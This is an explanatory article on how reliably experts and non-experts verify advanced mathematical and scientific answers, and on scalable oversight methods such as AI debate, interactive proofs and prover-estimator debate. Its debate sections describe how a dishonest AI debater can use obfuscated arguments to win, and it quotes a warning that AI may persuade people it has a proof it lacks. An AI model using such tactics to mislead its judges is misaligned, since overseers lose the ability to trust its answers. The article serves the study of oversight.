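# How well people can check PhD-level answers in science and mathematics, and what this means for overseeing advanced AI

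## What it means to check an expert's answer

Checking, or verifying, an answer means deciding whether it is correct. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond in ordinary language, now answer questions in mathematics and science at or above the level of a doctoral student. In 2026 they have also settled research problems on which specialists had made no progress. Most people who read such answers could not have written them, and many cannot tell whether they are correct. This matters to anyone who means to rely on an answer, and to the companies that build the models, because they use judgments of whether a model's answers are correct to train it further.

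Checking an answer can mean solving the problem oneself and comparing results, picking the right answer from a few options, following the argument step by step to look for a flaw, or trusting whoever vouches for it. Someone may be good at one of these and hopeless at another, both for questions with short answers and for long-open conjectures.

### A question with a short answer

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems that take expert mathematicians hours. In one public sample, the task is to find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 such that the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also be odd, with real coefficients, a leading coefficient of 1 and a coefficient of −19 on *x*, so that there is only one answer. The answer to submit is *p*(19), which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

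Solving this problem requires knowing one fact about the Chebyshev polynomials, a classical family that comes from the cosines of multiple angles. After rescaling, the curve for degree 19 splits into one line and nine ellipses, which is the rare property the problem calls for. Someone who doesn't know this may never solve the problem, even though the remaining work is only a page of arithmetic.

Recognising the answer among four options is easier, since a guess has a one in four chance of being right and the reader may be able to rule out a bad option. How much easier depends on the wrong options. For example, *x*¹⁹ − 19*x* is odd and has real coefficients, and its first and last coefficients are as required. Its value at 19 has 25 digits, like the right answer, but starts with 197 instead of 187. It passes every test that a casual reader would think of, but it is wrong because its curve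 has only two pieces.

A checker who sees the polynomial as well as the final number can do better. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics teaching, Osano (2026) calls a check "bounded" if it confirms a result with little work and without reconstructing it, such as putting a claimed solution back into its equation. Here, the checker can use a computer algebra program to factor *p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*) and count the factors. But such programs usually look for factors with rational coefficients, and with that setting the correct polynomial also yields just two. The nine ellipses appear only when the program allows irrational coefficients, so a careful outsider could run a sensible test and still reject the right answer.

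Most users of the problem set rely on trust. Epoch AI's script compares a submission with the known solution, so anyone who quotes the resulting score is trusting the problem's author. That is usually reasonable, but the first public sample problem, on a different topic, contained a formula that made no sense as printed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how its writer reported the fault to Epoch AI, apparently before anyone else had, and the problem's author then confirmed it. The fault was in the wording of the question, where readers might have been expected to notice it.

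### A proof

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the count never exceeding *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number.

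In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) shortened the proof and added personal comments that together show who could check what. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample and failed. Experts voting on whether the conjecture was true or false would also have failed to recognize the right answer, because most of them probably believed it was true.

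OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to go through the argument because he knew the algebraic number theory in it, and he reports that it did not take him long to convince himself. The shorter version of the argument has three main parts. First, a counting argument produces many numbers, in a suitable extension of the ordinary integers, that have absolute value 1 under every embedding in the complex plane. Second, shifting a high-dimensional lattice of points by those numbers creates many pairs at distance 1, and these pairs are still at distance 1 when the lattice is projected onto the plane. Third, an infinite tower of ever larger number systems allows the construction to continue as *n* grows. A mathematician from another field could follow the counting, but the existence of the tower rests on older theorems that are cited without proof, so even someone who checks every line takes something on trust.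 Part of an expert's advantage is knowing whether those theorems establish what the proof needs.

No quick test stands in for this reading. In the simplest explicit version, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which means that the guaranteed count overtakes a plain square grid only once *n* has some 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin has since raised δ to 0.014, and on that figure the crossover still lies beyond 10²¹ points. Nobody will draw the points and count. (Why checking is sometimes far cheaper than solving, and sometimes not, is a matter for theory.)

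Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment of the proof. His account also shows that someone can trust a result and still be wrong about what it is. When he first heard the news on a video call, he thought the model had *proved* the conjecture, when it had in fact disproved it, and he spent the evening revising his view of AI accordingly. Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, warns that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to come up with a correct one. Readers who go by appearances are easy to convince, and Osano notes from earlier research that undergraduates may rely on format and symbols when judging purported proofs. Victor Wang thinks fewer people would have been willing to check the details if the argument had been somewhat longer. People can also now accept a proof well before they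 understand it. For example, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis came as computer-certified code with no human-readable paper.

### Experts and skilled non-experts

From here on, a domain expert is someone who has, or is close to having, a PhD in the exact field of the question. A skilled non-expert has comparable training in a different field and is given time and reference material. This distinction follows GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA's experts held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field, while its non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. The question writers also tried each other's questions,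 which showed GPQA's makers, in an example from Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

Whether someone is a domain expert or a skilled non-expert depends on the question. Gowers has spent much of his career on combinatorics, the home field of Erdős's problem, but he was a skilled non-expert in the number theory used to solve it. Litt knew the number theory but had little experience with the problem. When an answer crosses fields, there may be no single domain expert to check it.

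### How verdicts train a model

After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The label, score or preference that guides this process is called the supervision signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources for it. People can judge the answers, typically by saying which of two they prefer. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution, which makes short-answer problems attractive for training as well as testing, as *First Proof* (2026) observes of FrontierMath. For open-ended tasks, another AI model can grade the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In all three cases, the score follows the checker's verdict even when the verdict is wrong,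 so the checker's mistakes become part of the training.

This works as long as the checker can judge the answers. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it how it will run. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a more capable system, for instance by giving the human judge an AI assistant or by having two models argue opposite sides. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 meant the efficient use of scarce human attention, and to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 meant the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The same paper finds no documented case of a leading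 AI company using such a method in production.

### Two error rates

A checker can go wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. The two rates can differ widely, and a single accuracy figure combines them in proportions that depend on how often the model under test answers correctly.

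Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so the false rejection rate is 5% and the false acceptance rate is 60%.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 accepted answers, 60 are wrong, or 6.6%. If the user accepted all 1,000 answers, 10% would be wrong, so a user who acts only on accepted answers is better off. But the checker's verdicts are correct in only 895 cases, or 89.5%, while marking every answer right without reading it would score 90%. The checker scores lower because it rejected more correct answers (45) than wrong ones (40).

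The acceptance count is no better a guide. If the model is right in a share θ of cases, *a* is the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the checker accepts a share θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a* of all answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this relation to show that an imperfect judge tends to overestimate the accuracy of weak models and underestimate that of strong ones. With *a* at 30% and *r* at 10%, the switch from overestimating to underestimating comes at a true accuracy of 75%. In the example above, the checker misses most of the mistakes but would still put the model's accuracy at 91.5%, close to the true 90%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

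Deference means accepting the model's answer because the model is usually right, without finding out whether this particular answer is right. A checker who defers completely says "right" every time, so their accuracy is the same as the model's. It rises as models improve, even though the checker never catches an error.

Partial deference similarly obscures how well a checker catches errors. If a better model answers 960 of the 1,000 questions correctly, its remaining mistakes may be subtler, so that the same checker passes 80% of them instead of 60%. With nothing else changed, the checker's verdicts are right 92% of the time, up from 89.5%, but the share of errors caught halves, from 40% to 20%. Another reason to expect such a decline is that, as UK AISI points out, attention is hard to sustain when nearly everything a reviewer sees is fine.

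Checkers can approve nearly all valid work and still miss most errors. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts where available. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A model at exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% for approving everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, flagging 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its overall accuracy was roughly 82%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore place the model that caught the most errors below a judge that approved everything without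 reading it.

The same separation can reveal an effect in human checkers that the total hides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and an invented language, and let them question a model that answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. Across all questions, reading the arguments made no significant difference to how much participants' accuracy improved. On the questions the model got wrong, however, those who had read them were clearly more accurate than the others, though this comparison was exploratory.

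Measuring that kind of effect requires wrong answers, and better models produce fewer of them. In the 1,000-question example, only the 100 wrong answers can be used to measure false acceptance. A model that is right 99% of the time would produce only ten, too few to distinguish a checker who catches half the errors from one who catches a third.

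## Theory: when checking is easier than solving

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, precisely describes the gap between solving and checking. Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 takes a minute on paper and gives 1,022,117. Finding the factors of 1,022,117 takes longer, because someone who tries each prime number in turn will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009. But once somebody supplies the factors, one multiplication confirms them. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer without finding it.

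### Certificates and their limits

A logic puzzle called 3-SAT works the same way. It has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The question is whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, and nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such puzzle as the puzzles grow. But to check a proposed solution, a person only has to substitute the values and confirm that each condition holds.

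NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the question directly. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. So it is still a conjecture that some questions in NP are harder to solve than to check in this sense.

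The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. One failed attempt doesn't prove that a 3-SAT puzzle has *no* solution, and a list of every failed attempt is too long to read. Nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for all unsolvable puzzles.

A claim that something holds in every case has the same difficulty, because it means that no exception exists. For example, a chemist who names a molecule's lowest-energy shape is claiming that no other shape has lower energy. One counterexample would refute this, but in general nothing equally short would confirm it. In mathematics, a proof is a certificate for a universal claim, though a true claim need not have a short proof. For some claims there are shortcuts, such as fast tests that can show that a number is prime without trying every possible factor.

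### Questioning someone who knows more

A checker can sometimes get further by asking questions. Take two graphs, in the mathematical sense of dots joined by lines. They count as the same if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. If they are the same, the relabelling is a certificate. If they differ, nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair, and a checker looking at two tangles of 1,000 dots may have no idea. A more capable prover can still convince the checker that they differ:

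1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which of the two originals it came from.
4. The checker compares the reply with the coin toss.

If the graphs differ, a capable prover gets this right every time. If they are really the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so a cheating prover can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. After 20 rounds, the checker's false acceptance rate is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, however capable the prover is, and its false rejection rate is zero. The checker never works out how the graphs differ. The method works because the checker holds a secret and knows exactly what a correct reply would be.

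Exchanges of this kind are called interactive proofs. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on this theorem to develop interactive proofs for overseeing AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a language model. The person accepts a claim only if it passes checks that each have a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

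Such checks are hard to find when the standard of correctness is somebody's judgment. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would then require something like reading the code that implements human judgment, which they consider implausible.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system as the source of hard questions. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

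Counting primes is one of their examples. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 26. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of her figures has to be wrong. If she claims 16 for the lower half, her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and she has to split it again. After about seven splits she is defending a single false claim, perhaps that 49 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and notice at the end that 49 is 7 × 7. For the primes up to a trillion, the debate would take about 40 splits.

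To turn this into a theorem, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program. Alone, the program can answer questions in P. If it examines an answer from Alice, it can handle NP, because Alice can supply the certificate. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only when she has a statement that the program accepts whatever Bob says next. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This includes claims about all cases, even when no certificate exists, because Bob now has to produce any exception.

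The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out a whole calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. If the calculation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob picked, and three for that step's output and its two inputs.

All this is for a judge that is a fixed program and never makes a mistake about the step it finally examines. Irving and colleagues discuss several ways in which a person might fall short:

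- People may rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a true premise that the judge finds incredible can lose the debate.
- The judge may not know the vocabulary. A dispute over a proof of several thousand pages might come down to one inference about "forgetful functors", and the judge would have to check its logic without knowing what these are.
- A debate may be too long to follow. The theorem still holds for a judge who sees only a few statements at a time, but people may judge worse that way.
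- One refuted point is supposed to lose the debate, even if the same debater made another point that still sounds convincing.
- Where a conclusion combines many pieces of evidence, the judge has to rule on the one piece in dispute. This works if the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, and may fail otherwise.
- Some arguments use concepts or methods of reasoning that nobody can reduce to rules, and the judge would need to be convinced that they are sound.
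- The judge must be able to trust any facts that the debaters reveal, and must not fall for manipulation.

They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer from the PSPACE result that people could supervise systems able to solve PSPACE problems, and argues that the theory should centre on learning instead.

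### When neither side can find the mistake

The PSPACE result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows which half of the range contains the false count. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater can often take this advantage away from an honest one by giving a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

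They show how to construct one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob cannot tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice then supports each true assertion with two true ones, and each false assertion with one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument rests on 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

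Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is. If Bob picks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the judge checks 100 different steps, there is a 90% chance that all of them are fine. A judge who started at even odds between a sound argument and one with a single error should still put the chance of an error at 47% after finding 100 good steps. An honest Bob can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

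Factoring is a cleaner example. A fast test can show that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say which range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since Bob could explain to the judge why the fast test deserves more trust than Alice's search. They had no such answer for their physics questions, and they believed they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. In the honest arguments they wrote for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

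The PSPACE guarantee therefore does not hold when the debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. This corresponds roughly to the class MA, in which a prover writes out a complete proof and a polynomial-time checker, which may use random choices, examines it. MA is closely related to NP, so the result is close to what ordinary certificates provide. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) works within this limit. It presents a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge.

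Barnes and Christiano note that experts can be justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Much of an expert's confidence comes from having seen many similar problems. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a model that recognises the right answer by pattern, but cannot explain it, may do better in a debate by arguing for a wrong answer that is easier to defend.

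### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that part down in turn. At each level, the scoring compares Bob's new estimates with his estimate from the level above, and Alice gains only if she predicted the direction of any discrepancy. At the lowest level, the judge rules on a single step.

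Suppose Alice's flawed argument has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps, and one of the 1,000 steps is wrong. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each part a 10% chance of containing the error. He then gives each section in the part Alice picks a 1% chance, and each step in the section she picks a 0.1% chance. The chances at each level add up to the chance he gave one level above, so Alice gains nothing by narrowing the argument down to a single step. If she then bets that this step is sound, she wins 0.001 when it is and loses 0.999 in the one case in 1,000 when it isn't, so on average she gains nothing from the bet either.

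The protocol's weakness appears when Alice's argument is sound and a dishonest Bob gives the same figures. His estimates at the lowest level are off by only 0.001, so Alice gains almost nothing by exposing him, even though together they imply that her true conclusion is false. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments, which limits false acceptances but causes false rejections.

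Honest provers therefore have a guarantee only for arguments that small errors cannot overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being flipped, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of flipping. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

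The guarantee also requires that Alice can answer every part of her own argument correctly and that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain summary of the method, Irving agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against. The proven bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each level, and for ten parts this is about a billion. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. Three researchers who later joined as authors found an error in the original proof's main theorem, in the definition of stability, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.

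In October 2026, Li and colleagues, a group that includes those three, published a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each individual question. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, favouring the parts that matter most to the conclusion. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part at each level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 190 debates catch her with 95% probability. If each claim rested on 99 studies or sub-studies, an exhaustive check would cover 970,299 items.

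They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than this if it can only put questions to the human judge, without access to how the judge decides. For the argument that needs all 1,000 steps, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time, on both sound and flawed versions, must therefore get the judge's verdict on at least 900 of them. Barnes had informally made the same objection to the 2025 protocol, saying that proofs that require every step are "out" and that the examples that first prompted the work remain unsolved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof assistants to check the mathematical claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

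### A person reading a physics derivation

Some parts of a physics derivation are easier to check than others. If it ends in a formula that should solve a known equation, the reader can substitute the formula into the equation, much as one can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. Substitution doesn't show whether the equation describes the physical system. The argument leading to the equation usually depends on every line, so the limit on long proofs applies to it.

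A reader can look for support outside the chain by checking the units, trying limiting cases or running a simulation. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but they left open whether a human judge can tell which pieces of evidence are independent. For example, if the derivation has lost a factor of 2, the units are still right, and so is every limit in which the answer should be zero, so passing both tests is no better evidence against this error than passing one. If a simulation uses random noise, a dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, as Irving and colleagues point out.

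The theorems also leave out the reader's own mistakes, because they assume that the judge's verdict on a single step is correct. A reader who wrongly faults 2% of sound lines, at random, will find at least one supposed error in 55% of sound 40-line derivations. A debate that narrows the dispute to one line would cut this to 2%, provided that an honest opponent can find the line that matters.

But the disputed line may well be something like "the field varies slowly, so we drop the second term". Deciding whether the term is small enough to drop takes experience with similar problems, and readers who lack it may all make the same mistake, in which case a majority vote among them would not help. In the discussion with Barnes and others, Irving accepted that systematic bias in the human judge can break the guarantee however well the training goes, and he gave checking AI safety research as a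 case where people are prone to optimism. Only tests on people can establish how often real readers get such a line right.

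## Tests of people checking without AI help

### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA, which appeared in 2023, can be used to compare experts and non-experts on the same 448 questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, domain experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with plenty of time and web access.

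Despite that effort, the non-experts scored only nine percentage points above guessing. If everyone either knew the answer or picked an option at random, the non-experts knew 12% of the answers and the experts knew 53%.

The way the questions were chosen explains part of the gap. GPQA consists of questions meant to be unanswerable by web search, and they were selected partly because non-experts got them wrong. The selection rule is strictest for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that has become a standard test for language models. A question qualified only if both experts who tried it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not.

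Such a filter lowers non-experts' scores without any change in what they know. If three non-experts guessed at random on every question, they would score 25% overall. If every question that two or three of them got right were then removed, they would score about 17% on the rest, while the experts would score 100% by construction. The 34% for the full set therefore describes non-experts on questions chosen to be hard for them, and they would probably do better on a random sample of doctoral-level questions.

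GPQA also tests whether people can answer questions, not whether they can check a worked solution. Its results apply to checking only if the checker answers the question independently and accepts a proposed answer when the two match. An expert who is right 65% of the time would then reject 35% of right answers, though some of those rejections may be due to errors in the answer key. If the expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expert would accept about 12% of wrong answers. Under the same assumptions, a non-expert would accept 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If half of all proposed answers were right, 85% of the answers the expert accepted would be right, compared with 61% of those the non-expert accepted.

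A worked solution could raise or lower these figures, because it gives readers steps to check but may also persuade them of something false.

### Students judging proofs

Research on mathematics teaching comes closer to testing how well people check answers, because participants read a complete argument and decide whether it proves the theorem. In 2003, Annie Selden and John Selden interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into their first course on proof. They showed each student four arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*.

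Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't help a reader find the one argument that proves it. Another argument begins by writing *n* = 3*m*, which assumes the conclusion. A third goes from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to "3 divides *n*" without giving a reason. The last contains multiple errors, including using *n* for several different numbers.

On first reading, the students gave 15 right verdicts and 8 wrong ones, and were unsure in 9 cases. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes this as chance level. That is slightly harsh, because guessing in the unsure cases would have brought the students to about 61% on average. But 32 responses from eight people are too few to distinguish 61% from 50%.

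In all eight wrong verdicts, the students accepted an invalid argument. They then reread the arguments and discussed them with the interviewer, who also taught their course. By the end they had 26 of the 32 verdicts right, and all six mistakes were again acceptances of invalid arguments, giving a false acceptance rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of zero. The interviewer never revealed which arguments were proofs, but she asked probing questions and explained conventions, so students working alone might have improved less.

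Most of the faults the students noticed were local, such as a wrong equation or a confusing symbol. They rarely asked whether the whole argument led from the theorem's assumption to its conclusion. On first reading, four of the eight students accepted the argument that assumes its conclusion, and only two rejected it. One student said she could "see it better than the rest".

Ruiz, Roh and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Students' Beliefs and Knowledge Regarding Mathematical Proof*, looked at this weakness more directly. They told 12 undergraduates that every proof they would see was sound but might not prove the theorem shown with it. Some of the proofs established the converse instead. For example, every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, but the converse is false because 9 is a multiple of 3 and not of 6.

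Eight of the students had taken at least two proof-based courses, and they usually noticed when a proof had the wrong starting point or conclusion. The four who had taken none mainly checked whether each line followed from the last, and did not reliably tell a theorem from its converse. The two groups saw different theorems, so the size of the difference between them means little, but the Seldens had found the same kind of mistake 20 years earlier.

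People can correctly reject a flawed proof without finding the fault. Weber describes a study he and Lara Alcock published in 2005, in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason.

### Mathematicians judging the same proofs

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave the Seldens' four arguments and two others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. A camera hidden in the screen tracked where each person looked. This is how many accepted each argument:

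| Argument | Mathematicians (of 12) | Undergraduates (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangle of errors | 0 | 9 |
| Proof that the Seldens considered valid | 7 | 11 |
| Unexplained step to "3 divides *n*" | 5 | 4 |
| Assumes its conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/*x*, found by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4*k* + 1, with a false line | 0 | 8 |

Inglis and Alcock regard three of the arguments as clearly mistaken: the tangle, the one that assumes its conclusion and the one about primes. The undergraduates accepted these in 28 of 54 cases (52%). The mathematicians rejected them in all 36 cases, but with so few cases, the rate at which mathematicians accept such arguments could still be as high as about 8%.

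The mathematicians did no better than the undergraduates on the argument that the Seldens considered valid. Five of the 12 mathematicians (42%) rejected it, compared with 39% of the undergraduates. One mathematician complained that it had most of the ingredients but in the wrong order. Training seems to have helped the mathematicians catch clear mistakes, but not recognize a sound argument that was badly written.

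The mathematicians did better even though the two groups' total reading times did not differ significantly. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason that would justify each step. In the third argument in the table, the missing reason is that 3 is prime. The same step would fail for 4, because 6 × 6 is a multiple of 4 but 6 is not.

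Even so, mathematicians do not prove every step to themselves. Weber asked eight of them to think aloud while judging the Seldens' arguments and up to four harder ones. They all did research, but none in number theory, the field of the arguments. Together they came across 225 claims that they could reasonably judge:

- They accepted 122 at once, without comment.
- They rejected 20 and could not decide on 6.
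- They hesitated over the other 77 and then accepted them. In 15 of these cases they worked out what amounted to a proof, and in 33 they reasoned more loosely from the properties of the numbers involved. In 19 they relied on examples, and the last 10 fitted no category.

So they produced their own proofs for about 7% of the claims. One mathematician accepted that 3^*a* + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even *a*, after trying only *a* = 2. That claim is true, but the argument about primes contains a false one that could pass the same kind of test. It says that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does so too. This holds for 5, 13, 17 and 25 but fails for 9 and 21, so someone who tried one of those six numbers at random would have a two in three chance of finding that it held.

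Some of the eight mathematicians could not reach a verdict on the harder arguments. Four could not decide whether one step was correct in a valid proof published in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The time limit for the harder arguments was 45 minutes, and only two mathematicians finished all four arguments. Those who reached a verdict on a harder argument agreed with each other.

### Why mathematicians disagree

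When mathematicians disagree about a short proof, some of them may have missed a fault, or they may all have seen it and differ on whether it matters. Inglis and Alcock suggested that pointing out the fault could distinguish the two cases, because it should quickly settle the disagreement if some had missed it.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians were. Those who had accepted it then read a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict.

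Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Some participants may have been defending a verdict they had already given, but the unexplained step in the Seldens' third argument also suggests that standards differ. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw how to justify that step, but they struggled to decide whether the student was entitled to leave it unexplained, because they didn't know which theorems the course had already covered. Five finally called the argument invalid, all with reservations.

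The disagreement may also be narrower than the 2013 result suggests. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that those using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might not share their view.

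*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which were attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. The supposed author affected how the mathematicians evaluated identical text. Some of this is reasonable, because an expert who skips a step probably knows how to fill it, while a student may not. It is much less clear what a skipped step implies when the author is an AI system.

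These results complicate the use of experts as the standard of correctness. Experts can agree that a line is false, but whether an argument with a gap is judged correct may depend on which expert one asks. Any error rate calculated from those judgments may then also depend on the choice of expert.

### How well people know what they have understood

People who know they are bad at checking answers can ask for help. Osano cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding. He adds that the least competent people are the worst at judging their own understanding, though a weak correlation alone doesn't show this.

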